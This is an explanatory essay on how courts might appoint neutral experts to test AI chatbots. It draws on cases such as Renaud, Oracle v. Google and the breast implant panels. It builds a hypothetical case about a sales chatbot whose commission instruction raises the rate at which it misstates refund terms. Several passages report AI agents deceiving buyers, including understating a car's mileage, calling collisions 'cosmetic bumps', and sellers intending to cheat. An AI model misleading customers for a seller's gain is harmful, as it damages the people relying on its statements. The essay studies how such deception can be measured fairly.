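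Judge Weinshienk appointed Dr Pavlik, an expert in geochemistry and hydrology, to assess whether one measurement could support the residents' estimate of their exposure, not what had caused their illnesses. Pavlik reported that it was "unsound scientific practice" to apply a reading from one place and moment to 11 years of releases. The judge excluded the estimate and dismissed the case because the residents had no other adequate proof of exposure. Owen (1992), writing for the appeals court in *Renaud v. Martin Marietta Corporation*, upheld her decision and called the point "little more than common sense".

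A neutral expert could answer a similar question about a chatbot without running any test. If the customers' expert tested one version in March and claimed that the result held for every sale in the previous two years, the judge could limit the neutral expert's task to assessing whether that inference was sound. This might take a few days and would spare both sides an expensive experiment on the wrong version.

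*Renaud* also shows that an expert's label can affect whether the parties may depose them. Weinshienk (1990), in *Renaud v. Martin Marietta Corp.*, wrote that she had appointed her experts under Rule 706, which entitles the parties to a deposition. When the residents complained that they had not been allowed to depose Pavlik, Owen replied that the experts had been "more technical advisors" than Rule 706 witnesses, so a deposition was inappropriate. The residents therefore never questioned Pavlik, whose report had supported the dismissal of their case. The order in the chatbot case should cite the rule and state that the parties may depose the tester.

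In the third case, the court refused to appoint a neutral expert. Kaidi, a Chinese manufacturer, wanted a declaration that its product did not infringe a patent held by Okin. The outcome depended on whether the product contained a two-part guide, and each side's expert had testing to discuss. Feldstein and colleagues report that Kaidi asked for a neutral expert to assess the guide, arguing that the rival tests would make the case more complicated than the product. In 2015 the Maryland federal court accepted that starkly conflicting testimony on complex matters can make a neutral expert more desirable. But it found the technology relatively simple and left the parties' experts to explain it as usual.

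The retailer could make the same argument. Anyone can see whether a chatbot said thirty days or sixty, and a judge who asks only whether the subject is hard to understand may refuse to appoint a tester. The customers should therefore base their request on the fact that cross-examination can explain a test that an expert presents but cannot reveal the tests that a party's consultants ran and discarded. *NEC v. Hyundai*, which Feldstein and colleagues also describe, offers some support. In that case, a Virginia court appointed an expert after finding that the parties' own experts had become advocates who disagreed about everything.

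### What an order for an AI tester should settle

There seems to be no well-known case of a court appointing a neutral expert to test an AI system's behaviour. One may exist, because many appointment orders appear only on the docket, without a published opinion. The *Ai-Daiwa* order is a useful model because the court appointed an engineer to test physical devices under detailed terms the parties had agreed.

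The judge should first decide what question the tester will answer. The engineer in *Ai-Daiwa* had to find out whether the devices met the agreed specifications and whether they failed because of bad manufacture or bad design. In the order for the chatbot case, the judge might ask how much the commission instruction changed the rate at which a named version misstated refund terms, in conversations like those shoppers had in 2025. "Did the chatbot deceive customers?" would be a bad question, because the tester would have to decide what deception means and guess at intent.

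The retailer should then have to give the tester the preserved version of the chatbot, with enough capacity to run the whole test. If the retailer only rents the model, access may require a separate arrangement with its developer. The tester also needs the shoppers' logs to choose realistic questions. In *Ai-Daiwa*, the parties had thirty days to hand over the first materials, and the engineer could ask for more. If the parties disagreed about whether the engineer should see a document, neither could supply it until the judge ruled.

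The parties in *Ai-Daiwa* also supplied the devices, ten from each of three groups. Their terms did not require them to choose at random, so each company could have picked devices that suited it. Ten is also a small sample: if a fault affects a fifth of all devices, there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten chosen at random include no faulty ones. A tester of an AI system can run thousands of conversations, and the order should let the tester, not the retailer, draw the sample from the logs.

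The tester will see shoppers' messages and possibly trade secrets, and should agree in writing to use them only for the case and to delete them afterwards. The tester should also keep the sealed questions from the parties. The order should say whether the tester may send the questions to any outside service, such as another company's language model that scores the replies.

Rule 706 does not specify who may speak to the expert in private. Cecil and Willging found that about half the judges who answered had let parties talk to the expert separately. In one battery patent case, *Leesona v. Varta*, the judge forbade direct contact and had all materials pass through the court. A complete ban would be awkward for an AI test, because the tester may need the retailer's engineers when a connection fails outside court hours. The order could allow written technical requests that go to both sides at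 once, and require anything about the content of the test to go through the court. It should also cover the judge's conversations with the tester. The *Ai-Daiwa* terms let the judge have informal conversations with the engineer that would not appear in any report. Cecil and Willging describe another judge who kept a record of such conversations and showed it to the parties, which is better when a remark about early results could influence the outcome.

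The judge also has to specify in the order whether the tester designs the test or only runs one designed by the parties. In *Ai-Daiwa*, the engineer had to consult both sides but had sole discretion over the procedure. This avoids deadlock, but it leaves the specification to one person, and even a tester with no client to please can fall into specification search. If the tester only runs the parties' plan, every gap will lead to another dispute. The best arrangement is probably for the tester to draft the plan, take one round of written comments and file the final version before the main run, with the judge deciding any serious objection.

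In *Ai-Daiwa*, the companies could watch the tests if the engineer consented, but they could not take part, and the engineer had to film everything. A party that watched a sealed chatbot test would see the questions too early, so the tester can instead record the screen and release the recording afterwards.

The parties in *Ai-Daiwa* received a final report and then had 21 days to ask for a deposition of up to seven hours each. An order appointing a tester for a chatbot should also require a preliminary report. The retailer's staff might notice a scoring mistake, which the tester could correct before anyone repeated the figure in court. But a draft also lets each side press for a better number, so comments should be in writing and open to both sides, and the tester should keep the draft and explain every change. Releasing the questions and scoring key before the answers, as in a sealed test,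 would reduce this pressure.

Finally, the tester should keep every run, including pilots, refusals, failed connections and replies that a scoring rule excluded, with the date, version and settings of each. Rule 706 requires the expert to report findings, but a tester might in good faith not count an abandoned pilot as one. A lost run is also hard to replace, because outputs vary and developers retire models, as Spencer Fane's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* points out.

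Relying on the general law on disclosure would be unwise. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the plaintiff had an agreement that protected its expert's "notes, drafts, or communications", but Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the magistrate judge did not think the wording clear enough to cover the expert's AI prompts. The district court stayed the disclosure order sixteen days later, according to Minerva26 (2026), so the magistrate judge's ruling offers less certainty than it first seemed to. A sentence in the appointment order entitling both sides to the complete log would avoid a dispute over disclosure.

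### Joint experts in England and court experts elsewhere

English courts can do something similar. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, when several parties want expert evidence on the same issue, the court can direct that a single joint expert give it. The parties normally choose the expert together, and if they cannot agree, the court can choose from their list. Each party may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and later ask written questions about the report.

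A joint expert usually replaces the parties' own experts, whereas an expert under Rule 706 serves alongside them. Replacing the parties' experts removes most of the reward for searching for a favourable result, since a party has no witness of its own to present it. But in *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a party with good reasons for doubting the joint report may be allowed to call its own expert. English courts also don't use joint experts in every technical case. In the *Getty* trial, Farid and Brox each gave evidence for one side.

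Civil-law countries such as Germany and France rely more heavily on court-appointed experts. A German judge selects the expert, writes the questions and can direct how the expert works. The court generally treats a report commissioned by a party as part of that party's argument, not as independent expert evidence. In France, the court's expert must give both parties a chance to take part in the investigation and respond to their written comments, often on a preliminary report. The judge can reject the expert's conclusions.

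The retailer would therefore gain less in a German court than in an American one by privately searching for a test specification that favoured it. It could still use the results to decide which questions to urge the court's expert to consider. If that expert chose a poor set of prompts, the customers would have to expose the mistake with their own test, which would carry less weight than the expert's.

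## Influence, cost and bias of neutral experts

Rule 706 has allowed American federal judges to appoint expert witnesses since 1975, but most never have. The best figures come from a survey that Cecil and Willging published in 1993 for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. They wrote to all 537 active district judges, and 431 replied. Only 86, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under the rule. Forty-five of them had done so once, and four had done so in ten or more cases.

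Of the other judges who answered a second question, 87% thought that a court-appointed expert could help in some kinds of case, most often patent disputes. To find out why so few had appointed one, Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges for their reasons. Fifty considered an appointment an extraordinary step that few cases justify. Thirty-nine mentioned respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties, not the judge, gather the evidence. Fourteen said it was difficult to pay the expert, and fourteen said it was difficult to find someone neutral. Judges also usually had to notice the need themselves, and often did so too late. Of 61 judges who had made an appointment and said whose idea it was, 54 said it was their own.

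Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on the same scale, so the 20% figure describes judges of more than thirty years ago. Cecil said in an undated CancerNetwork report, *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, that appointments were still rare but had increased somewhat.

### Why agreement with the expert proves little

Opponents of Rule 706 worry that the court's expert will in effect decide the case. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved in line with the expert's advice. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said it had and two said it had not. In the other five cases, the expert had only explained the technical issues, or the judge had combined the expert's information with other evidence.

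These answers show that the experts influenced the judges, but not that the experts were right. A judge who always followed the expert would report perfect agreement whether the expert was right 95% of the time or 60%. The judges were also describing their own decisions, and there was no independent answer to check those decisions against.

The way judges choose cases for Rule 706 also makes high agreement likely. Many appointed an expert because the parties' experts contradicted each other on nearly everything, or because one side had no credible expert. When the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, almost any new testimony will sway the outcome. Of the 51 judges, 21 volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only, or even the main, reason for the outcome.

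Suppose that in the chatbot case the neutral tester reports that the commission instruction raises the misstatement rate by five percentage points, and the customers win. They would probably also have won if a faulty scoring rule had produced the five points. Only checking the test itself can justify confidence in the result, so both sides need the tester's complete log.

Juries may defer even more than judges. Cecil and Willging heard of a dozen jury trials in which the court's expert seemed to dominate the other experts, and some of the judges regretted letting jurors know that the court had appointed the expert. Experiments with mock jurors are less consistent. *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (Brekke, Enko, Clavet and colleagues, 1991) found no sign that jurors in a simulated rape trial gave a court-appointed expert more weight than an expert for one side. *Reaction of Mock Jurors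 to Testimony of a Court Appointed Expert* (Cooper and Hall, 2000) found that jurors in a simulated civil case tended to follow the court's expert. The effect may depend on whether jurors also hear the parties' experts disagree, as they usually do in trials where judges appoint an expert.

### The breast implant panels

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama handled the pre-trial work for the federal cases, known together as MDL 926, which numbered more than 27,000 by October 1999. In 1996 he appointed four scientists under Rule 706 to review the research and record testimony that courts across the country could use. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) is a Federal Judicial Center study of their work.

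The scientists had expected to spend four to six hours a week on the panel for about a year. They delivered their report in November 1998 and gave eight days of videotaped testimony in April 1999. In March 2001 the tapes still needed editing, and many of the cases had settled. Most of the panel thought they could have finished within a year if the court had set firmer deadlines.

Choosing the scientists and paying them cost $939,984, of which the federal courts paid $733,645 and the parties the rest. The parties paid at least another $1,157,595 for two lawyers who represented the scientists and handled their contact with everyone else. Editing the tapes had cost $164,945 by December 2000, which brought the total to about $2.26 million, more than half of it for lawyers.

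Robert Jones, a federal judge in Oregon, had about 70 of the implant cases and obtained similar advice in four months for about $76,000. His four scientists served as technical advisors, not witnesses, and helped him decide whether the plaintiffs' experts met the standard for admission. The parties could question them only at a short hearing. Both panels found little or no good evidence that implants caused the diseases, and later independent reviews reached the same conclusion.

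The Oregon case also includes an exception to the pattern of judges agreeing with their experts. The epidemiologist among Jones's advisors thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally reasoned as their field requires, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds.

### Oracle v. Google

In *Oracle v. Google*, Oracle claimed that Google's Android system for mobile phones infringed its patents and copyrights in the Java programming platform. In Alsup (2011), *Memorandum Opinion Regarding Rule 706 Expert*, Judge William Alsup explained why he wanted a neutral economist. Oracle's expert had first valued a licence for the disputed material at between $1.4 billion and $6.1 billion, while Google valued it at zero, or at most about $100 million. Alsup appointed James Kearl of Brigham Young University, and each side paid half of his monthly bills. A San Francisco lawyer represented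 Kearl without charge, which avoided the largest expense of the implant panel.

Alsup provisionally separated the question of damages from the trial on whether Google had infringed, to give Kearl more time. A long criminal trial then delayed the case anyway, so the neutral expert was not responsible for the whole delay.

Before the 2012 trial, both companies asked the court to exclude parts of Kearl's report, and the court partly granted their requests, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Daubert Motions Against Dr. James Kearl*. The trial ended without a damages phase. Google then listed $986,978 for the court's expert in its bill of costs, an amount Oracle described in its objections as Google's share. If Oracle paid the same amount, the expert had cost nearly $2 million before any jury heard him. In September 2012 Alsup ordered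 Oracle to reimburse Google's share, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Oracle to pay Google $1 million in court costs* (2012).

An appeals court later revived the copyright claim, and Kearl had to update his work. In May 2016 both sides again moved to exclude parts of his testimony (Alsup, 2016, *Memorandum Opinion re Motions in Limine Concerning Rule 706 Expert*). Later that month the jury found that Google's use of the material was fair use, so there were no damages to calculate.

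| | Oregon panel | National panel | Oracle v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral experts | Four technical advisors | Four Rule 706 witnesses | One Rule 706 witness |
| Lawsuits | About 70 | About 27,000 | 1 |
| Cost | $76,000 | $2.26 million | Nearly $2 million by 2012 |
| Cost per lawsuit | $1,100 | $84 | Nearly $2 million |
| Testimony | Questions at one hearing | Eight days on videotape | None before a jury |

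The national panel cost the most of the three in total but the least per lawsuit. Many claims could similarly share the cost of a neutral test of a widely used AI model if they concerned the same version and behaviour. The cost of testing one retailer's chatbot could not be shared this way, because few other cases would involve its system prompt and refund terms.

A chatbot test should still cost far less than either large example. The implant scientists had to read more than 2,000 documents from the parties, while the tester generates most of the evidence in a few days. If the work takes 150 hours at $400 an hour, the fee is $60,000, and the charge for running the model is small by comparison. The greater risk is paying for an answer that nobody needs, as happened with Kearl, so the judge should first decide whether a difference in misstatement rates would affect the verdict under the law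 the customers rely on.

### When one side cannot pay

If the parties split a $60,000 fee equally, the customers have to pay $30,000 during the case. If they lose, they may also have to reimburse the retailer's half. The full $60,000 could be more than a small group of customers can hope to win.

A judge may order the richer party to advance the whole fee. Cecil and Willging found that judges were very reluctant to do this. Many said that if one party were poor, they would decide as well as they could on the evidence already before them. Cecil and Willging found only six cases in which a judge had appointed an expert although a party could not pay. Three were brought by prisoners without lawyers complaining about prison conditions, and the judges expected the state to pay. In another, a poor family blamed toxic chemicals for its illnesses. The judge doubted the defendant's experts, and the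 defendant agreed to pay for a neutral expert.

Public money is rarely available for court-appointed experts in civil cases, though the government pays for them in criminal cases and when it takes land. The federal courts paid most of the cost of Pointer's panel because its work would serve the whole country. They turned down Jones's request for about $60,000, so the parties in Oregon had to pay.

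In the prisoners' cases, some sign that the complaint had merit helped to persuade the judges. The customers could offer a small pilot test for the same purpose. If it showed a difference worth investigating, the judge could order the retailer to advance the fee up to a cap, with the possibility of reallocating it at the end. The retailer should not pay the tester directly, because a tester who sends every invoice to one side may begin to treat that side as a client. Some judges in the survey avoided this by having the parties pay into an account from which the court paid the expert.

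### Conflicts of interest among appointed experts

Judges often find experts through people they already know. In 41 of the 66 appointments that Cecil and Willging examined, the judge chose the expert without suggestions from the parties, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. They found no case in which this had done harm. But a judge's acquaintances may share a narrow range of professional opinion, and the losing party may suspect bias. In Oregon, Judge Jones asked his first cousin, a retired medical professor, to help find the advisors, and neither side objected.

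Pointer was more careful. He gave the search to a six-member selection panel, which contacted hundreds of scientists over six months and spent more than 100 hours checking candidates in electronic records. The panel required each candidate to certify in writing that they had no ties to the litigation. One candidate said by phone that he had no conflicts, then declined to sign the form. Six months earlier he had testified for one of the defendants for at least $10,000.

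A dispute still arose after one of the four experts, while serving on the science panel, asked a defendant for money to support a conference on another subject. The plaintiffs discovered the request and asked Pointer to disqualify the expert and withdraw the report. He refused, since he had deliberately allowed contacts on matters unrelated to implants. He reasoned that a rule against all dealings with drug companies would have excluded many of the best-qualified academics. But he let the plaintiffs cross-examine the expert about the request at length.

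Oracle made a similar objection to Kearl because, after his appointment, he had testified for Samsung in a patent case against Apple. Samsung's phones ran Android, and Google had agreed to cover part of Samsung's defence. In Alsup (2015), *Order Denying Oracle's Motion to Disqualify Rule 706 Expert*, the judge pointed out that Rule 706 does not address neutrality. He kept Kearl because Kearl had only valued Samsung's patents as Apple used them and had given no opinion on Android or Google.

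Both judges asked whether the expert's outside work touched the disputed question. That test is reasonable for finished work, but less suitable for an expert who needs something from an interested company in future, as many people who test AI models do.

### Testers who depend on AI developers

Many good candidates to test a language model for a court have worked for a developer, taken its money or relied on it for access. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several charitable donors, announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent research on AI safety, including ways to test models. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath,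 Epoch AI's mathematics test.

Universities are not a complete solution. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked at computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

Researchers without such ties may still need a developer's goodwill. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers' terms of use discourage independent testing, because researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action. A court order can guarantee the tester access for one case but not for their next research project.

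None of this proves that a tie has changed a result. Bavli uses the term motivational bias for a researcher's tendency to favour one result because of personal interests. In his account, this bias distorts results when the researcher also has discretion over the method. A tie is therefore more likely to affect the result if the tester can choose the prompts and scoring rule after seeing some answers than if the tester has filed a detailed plan.

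In the chatbot case, a tester who depends on the developer of the underlying model might also be biased, perhaps surprisingly, towards the customers. The developer is not a party, but it has an interest in how the misstatements are explained. If they come from the retailer's commission instruction, the developer can say that its model works properly, but if they occur just as often without the instruction, the model looks unreliable. A conflict check that covered only the customers and the retailer would miss this connection.

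Pointer's form could be adapted for AI cases. Testers should use it to disclose past jobs, shares, grants, free credits, early access to unreleased models, and any agreement that lets a developer review findings before publication. It should also cover the tester's assistants, whom Pointer's court screened less strictly than the panel. Testers should have to report new ties until the case ends, since the implant dispute arose partly because there was no clear procedure for doing so. Excluding everyone with a tie would probably leave too few competent people. A judge could instead exclude only those who have worked on the model under test or whose findings the developer can block, and disclose the remaining ties to both sides.

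### What hiring does to an expert's judgement

Parties choose experts who already lean their way, so disagreement between hired experts does not prove that payment changed anyone's mind. Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and colleagues (2013) separated the two effects in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, and told each expert, at random, that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence.

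The experts used two standard instruments to estimate the risk that an offender would reoffend. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. In some comparisons the average gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, a typical prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts would. The gap was generally smaller on the instrument that relied more on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions, and less on judgement.

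Counting refund promises is more like using the factual instrument, so an AI tester's allegiance may have less effect on the score. It could have more effect on earlier choices, such as which questions to ask and what to exclude. The people who score doubtful replies should not know who is paying or whether a reply came from the condition with the commission instruction.

### Blind experts

In *Blind Expertise* (2010), the law professor Christopher Robertson proposed hiding from the expert which side is asking for an opinion. A party that wants an opinion goes to an intermediary, which chooses a qualified expert, passes on the case file and pays the fee. The party reads the opinion and decides whether to use it at trial, where the expert can truthfully say that they formed it without trying to please a client.

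Parties would have a reason to use the system if jurors believed such experts. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested this with 275 mock jurors, who watched a staged medical malpractice trial. When both experts were ordinary hired witnesses, 46% of the jurors found the doctor negligent. A blind expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called one. From 46%, doubling the odds would mean about 63% finding negligence if the patient had the blind expert and about 30% if the doctor did.

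Robertson also argues that blind experts on both sides would be safer than one court appointee. Suppose any competent, unbiased expert has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong answer. A single appointee would then give the court a wrong answer 10% of the time, without warning. If each side has a blind expert and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

The court could still be wrong more than 1% of the time, because the two experts would disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and somebody would have to choose between them. If the jury chose at random, it would be wrong in half of those cases, and the total error rate would be 1% + 9%, or 10%, the same as with one appointee. The advantage of appointing two experts is that their disagreement warns the court. If the court then asked a third independent expert and followed the majority, the error rate would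 fall to 2.8%.

The figures also depend on the errors being independent, and AI testers often share tools. If p is each expert's chance of error and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p at 10%, this is 1% when ρ is zero, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 9.1% when it is 0.9. Two testers might score the replies with the same language model, which might score "you have a month or two" as a correct statement of a thirty-day limit. They might also take their questions from the same public benchmark or copy the same mistake from the retailer's list of refund terms. The court would then take their agreement as confirmation. To reduce this risk, the intermediary should give the two testers different scoring models and different sources of questions, and have people read a random sample of the replies.

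Expert mining would still be possible, because a party could commission several blind opinions and use only one. If each of five independent experts has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 41%. The intermediary knows how many experts each party has used, so the court could require it to certify the number. Blinding also doesn't address ties to the developer, because testers have to know which system they are testing to run it properly.

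### The case for opposing testers

Defenders of the adversarial system can point out that a neutral tester has no strong reason to keep looking once they have a plausible answer, while a party that expects to lose has a strong reason to continue. Suppose the neutral tester asks the chatbot 1,000 single questions and finds that the commission instruction makes no difference. The customers remember that the false promises came late in long conversations, after a shopper had mentioned buying a gift. Their expert will therefore test long conversations, which the neutral tester may never think to do.

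The implant and Oracle cases both support this view. In the implant case, the plaintiffs' lawyers discovered the science panellist's contacts with a defendant, which a careful selection process had not prevented. In the Oracle case, the court excluded parts of Kearl's report because of the attacks on it. Alsup also recorded that Oracle's own damages expert had needed three attempts to produce a usable study.

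Chin, San Roque and McFadden (2020), in *The New Psychology of Expert Witness Procedure*, add that a court-appointed expert may have professional or ideological biases that go unexplored because the expert seems neutral. When a party hires the expert, everyone at least knows which way to adjust for bias. They also warn that the judge's choice of expert may decide the case. In AI testing, some researchers think that a false statement counts as deception only if the model internally represents the truth, while others look only at what it tells users. A judge who appointed an expert from either group might settle the dispute without realising it.

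But an opposing party can challenge only the evidence it can see, which excludes tests that the other side's consultant ran and did not disclose. Chin and colleagues also cite reviews of trial transcripts in which cross-examination did not always expose the uncertainty in expert evidence, and sometimes gave prosecution witnesses a chance to repair weak testimony. The argument also holds only if the two sides have similar resources. If the customers cannot afford an expert, nobody will test the long conversations.

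The strongest argument for adversarial experts therefore supports letting the parties challenge a neutral test, not doing without one. As with an agreed method, each side could add one test of its own to the neutral tester's plan before any results exist, and the tester could run both under the same conditions. The parties' experts would still have an incentive to find what the neutral tester missed. They might also be more candid. One defence lawyer in the implant litigation said that the parties' experts, speaking in front of scientists of equal standing, admitted things they would not normally have admitted in discovery.

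## A worked example: does a sales chatbot mislead for commission?

The shoppers' dispute with the retailer is hypothetical, and so are the dates, test results and verdicts below. The prices, hourly rates and research findings are real.

The customers sue for negligent misrepresentation and fraud. Negligent misrepresentation requires a careless false statement that the customer reasonably relied on. Fraud requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly. A judge hears the case without a jury.

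### From complaint to trial

| Week (hypothetical) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customers file their complaint and ask for a preservation order |
| 2 | The retailer freezes the chatbot, and the developer agrees to keep that version of the model running |
| 6 | The judge appoints a neutral tester under Rule 706 |
| 7–10 | Each side runs up to 500 pilot conversations on the frozen copy and files a pilot history |
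| 11–14 | The parties agree on the population of scenarios, and the tester writes 600 |
| 15–17 | The tester files a plan, the parties object and the judge rules |
| 18 | A computer draws 408 scenarios, and the custodian seals them and files their hashes |
| 19 | The tester runs the test once |
| 20–21 | The parties object to the questions and scoring key, then see the answers |
| 23–26 | The tester sends a preliminary report, takes written comments and files the final one |
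| 30–40 | The parties depose the tester and go to trial |

Most of the six months before the final report is spent agreeing on what to run, and the run itself takes about a day. The schedule is optimistic, since the parties in *Concord* needed about four months just to agree on a sample of records and produce it.

The agreed population is every conversation in 2025 in which a shopper asked about returning a product. A reviewer reads a sample of the logs and finds that half the shoppers asked vaguely ("can I send this back?") and half precisely ("can I return it on day 31?"). The tester writes scenarios in the same proportions. Both sides can still check the 192 scenarios that the computer does not draw.

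Researchers have already built similar tests. *TourMart* (2026) audits whether AI travel agents steer customers towards options that earn commission. In one scenario from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a scripted buyer asks an AI car seller five fixed questions, and a fixed rule compares each answer with the car's record. The seller gave the mileage as 90,000 km when it was 150,000, which the rule marked false. The seller also described two minor collisions as "cosmetic bumps", which the rule marked misleading.

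The judge must decide before the run whether answers of the second kind count. In the example they do not, and the tester adopts a rule like the one in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). Under this rule, the scorer must quote the chatbot's exact words and show that they contradict a written term. The rule misses half-truths, but both sides can check every mark.

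### How many conversations the test needs

The customers' pilot suggests that the chatbot misstates the terms in about 4% of conversations without the commission instruction and 8% with it. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the 5% level, using a two-sided test, which would also pick up a fall. If all conversations were independent, each condition would need

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 550

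The tester plans to run each scenario ten times, however, and repeats of a scenario are not independent. A chatbot that gets a question about opened headphones wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios and not from chance between runs of the same one. At zero, a repeat is worth as much as a new scenario, and at one it adds nothing. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish for the design effect, the factor by which this clustering multiplies the number of runs needed. With k runs per scenario,

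design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The tester then needs 550 × 3.7 = 2,035 runs in each condition. At 10 runs per scenario, that rounds up to 204 scenarios, or 2,040 runs.

An expert who analysed those 2,040 runs as if they were independent would report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be. If the commission had no effect, the expert would have a 31% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a larger distortion in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

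The value of 0.3 is a guess, and perhaps a low one. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents on two sets of difficult questions, up to 64 times per question, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest came from a model that answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly. That may be the closest match to the chatbot, whose misstatements are also rare, but the tasks were very different. If ρ were 0.6, the tester would need 352 scenarios per condition. A pilot may not estimate ρ well enough either, since *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations by Eldridge and colleagues in which pilots were usually too small to do so.

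Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, more scenarios with fewer repeats give a more precise result. The tester could get the same power from 550 scenarios run once each. Even with unlimited repeats, the tester would need 165 scenarios (550 × 0.3). Ten repeats make sense here because a person has to write and check every scenario, while another run costs a few cents.

The figure of 204 also assumes that each condition has its own scenarios, which makes 408 in total. The tester could instead use the same scenarios in both conditions and compare each scenario's two error rates. Miller recommends this matching for comparing two models, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out. If the scenarios' error rates in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 125 scenarios are enough, each run ten times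 per condition. If the correlation is 0.8, about 80 are enough. Matching is usually better, but in this example the judge keeps the sets separate so that the lawyers can check the result with a calculator. A computer assigns scenarios to the conditions at random.

### Three hypothetical results

The intervals in the table allow for clustering, assuming ρ turns out to be 0.3. The overall figures are based on 2,040 runs per condition, and the figures for each wording on 1,020.

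| Hypothetical result | Questions | With instruction | Without | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rise | All | 8.5% | 4.0% | 4.5 | 1.7 to 7.3 |
| | Vague | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5.0 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| | Precise | 7.5% | 3.5% | 4.0 | 0.2 to 7.8 |
| No detectable rise | All | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.2 |
| Rise under one wording | All | 8.5% | 4.0% | 4.5 | 1.7 to 7.3 |
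| | Vague | 13.0% | 4.5% | 8.5 | 3.8 to 13.2 |
| | Precise | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.5 | −2.7 to 3.7 |

**Clear rise.** The customers can fairly argue that the commission instruction roughly doubled the misstatements, whichever way shoppers asked, but not that it caused all of them, because the chatbot also made mistakes without it. On the simplest assumption, the instruction accounts for 4.5 of every 8.5 misstatements, or 53% (interval about 23% to 71%). For any one shopper who was misled, it is therefore only just "more likely than not" that the instruction was the cause.

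The retailer may fairly reply that more than nine in ten answers were correct, and that the rise could be as small as 1.7 points. In cross-examination, its lawyer asks the tester what happens if ρ is really 0.7. The interval widens to 0.5–8.5 points, which still excludes zero. If the plan did not include a neutral instruction of the same length, the lawyer would do better to ask whether one would have had the same effect.

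This result is good evidence that the instruction made the chatbot less accurate, but not that anyone at the retailer knew. In the hypothetical verdict, the customers win on negligence because the retailer gave its chatbot a sales target and never checked how the target affected its refund answers. Anthropic's *Before building with Claude*, a guide for companies that build support chatbots, advises testing prompts and aiming for 100% accuracy in basic company and product information. Such a guide doesn't set a legal standard, but it makes the failure to check harder to excuse. The fraud claim fails unless emails or earlier tests show that somebody had seen the problem and left the instruction in place.

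The retailer can fairly argue that the test had a good chance of finding a four-point rise and did not find one, and that the customers have the burden of proof. It cannot claim that commission makes no difference, because its own plan counts only a rise of up to one point as negligible, and the interval extends to 3.2 points. If there was really no rise, the tester would have needed about 2,230 scenarios per condition to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than one point.

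Real studies also produce ambiguous results like this. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether AI agents running simulated businesses misled others more when their revenue was falling. For agents with falling revenue, the estimated odds of misleading others were 0.85 times those of other agents, but the interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45. The study therefore neither detected an effect of financial pressure nor ruled out a large one.

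The customers may fairly point out that the chatbot misstated the terms in more than 4% of conversations in both conditions. Equal rates do not show that a seller is honest. In one simulated market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers with no stated objective always intended to cheat their customers, just as sellers told to be self-interested did. In the hypothetical verdict, the fraud claim loses its main support, but the negligence claim can still succeed because the customers do not have to prove a motive for a careless misstatement.

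**Rise under one wording.** The overall figures are the same as for the clear rise, but the figures for each wording differ. To judge whether the wording matters, the tester should compare the two effects, 8.5 and 0.5 points, and not infer a difference merely because one interval excludes zero and the other includes it. The effects differ by 8.0 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 13.6, so the wording seems to matter.

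The retailer might object that two comparisons give two chances of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for AI tests, handles this with Holm's correction, which requires the smaller of two p-values to be below 0.025 before the other is judged at 0.05. The comparison on the vague questions passes easily, with a p-value of about 0.0004.

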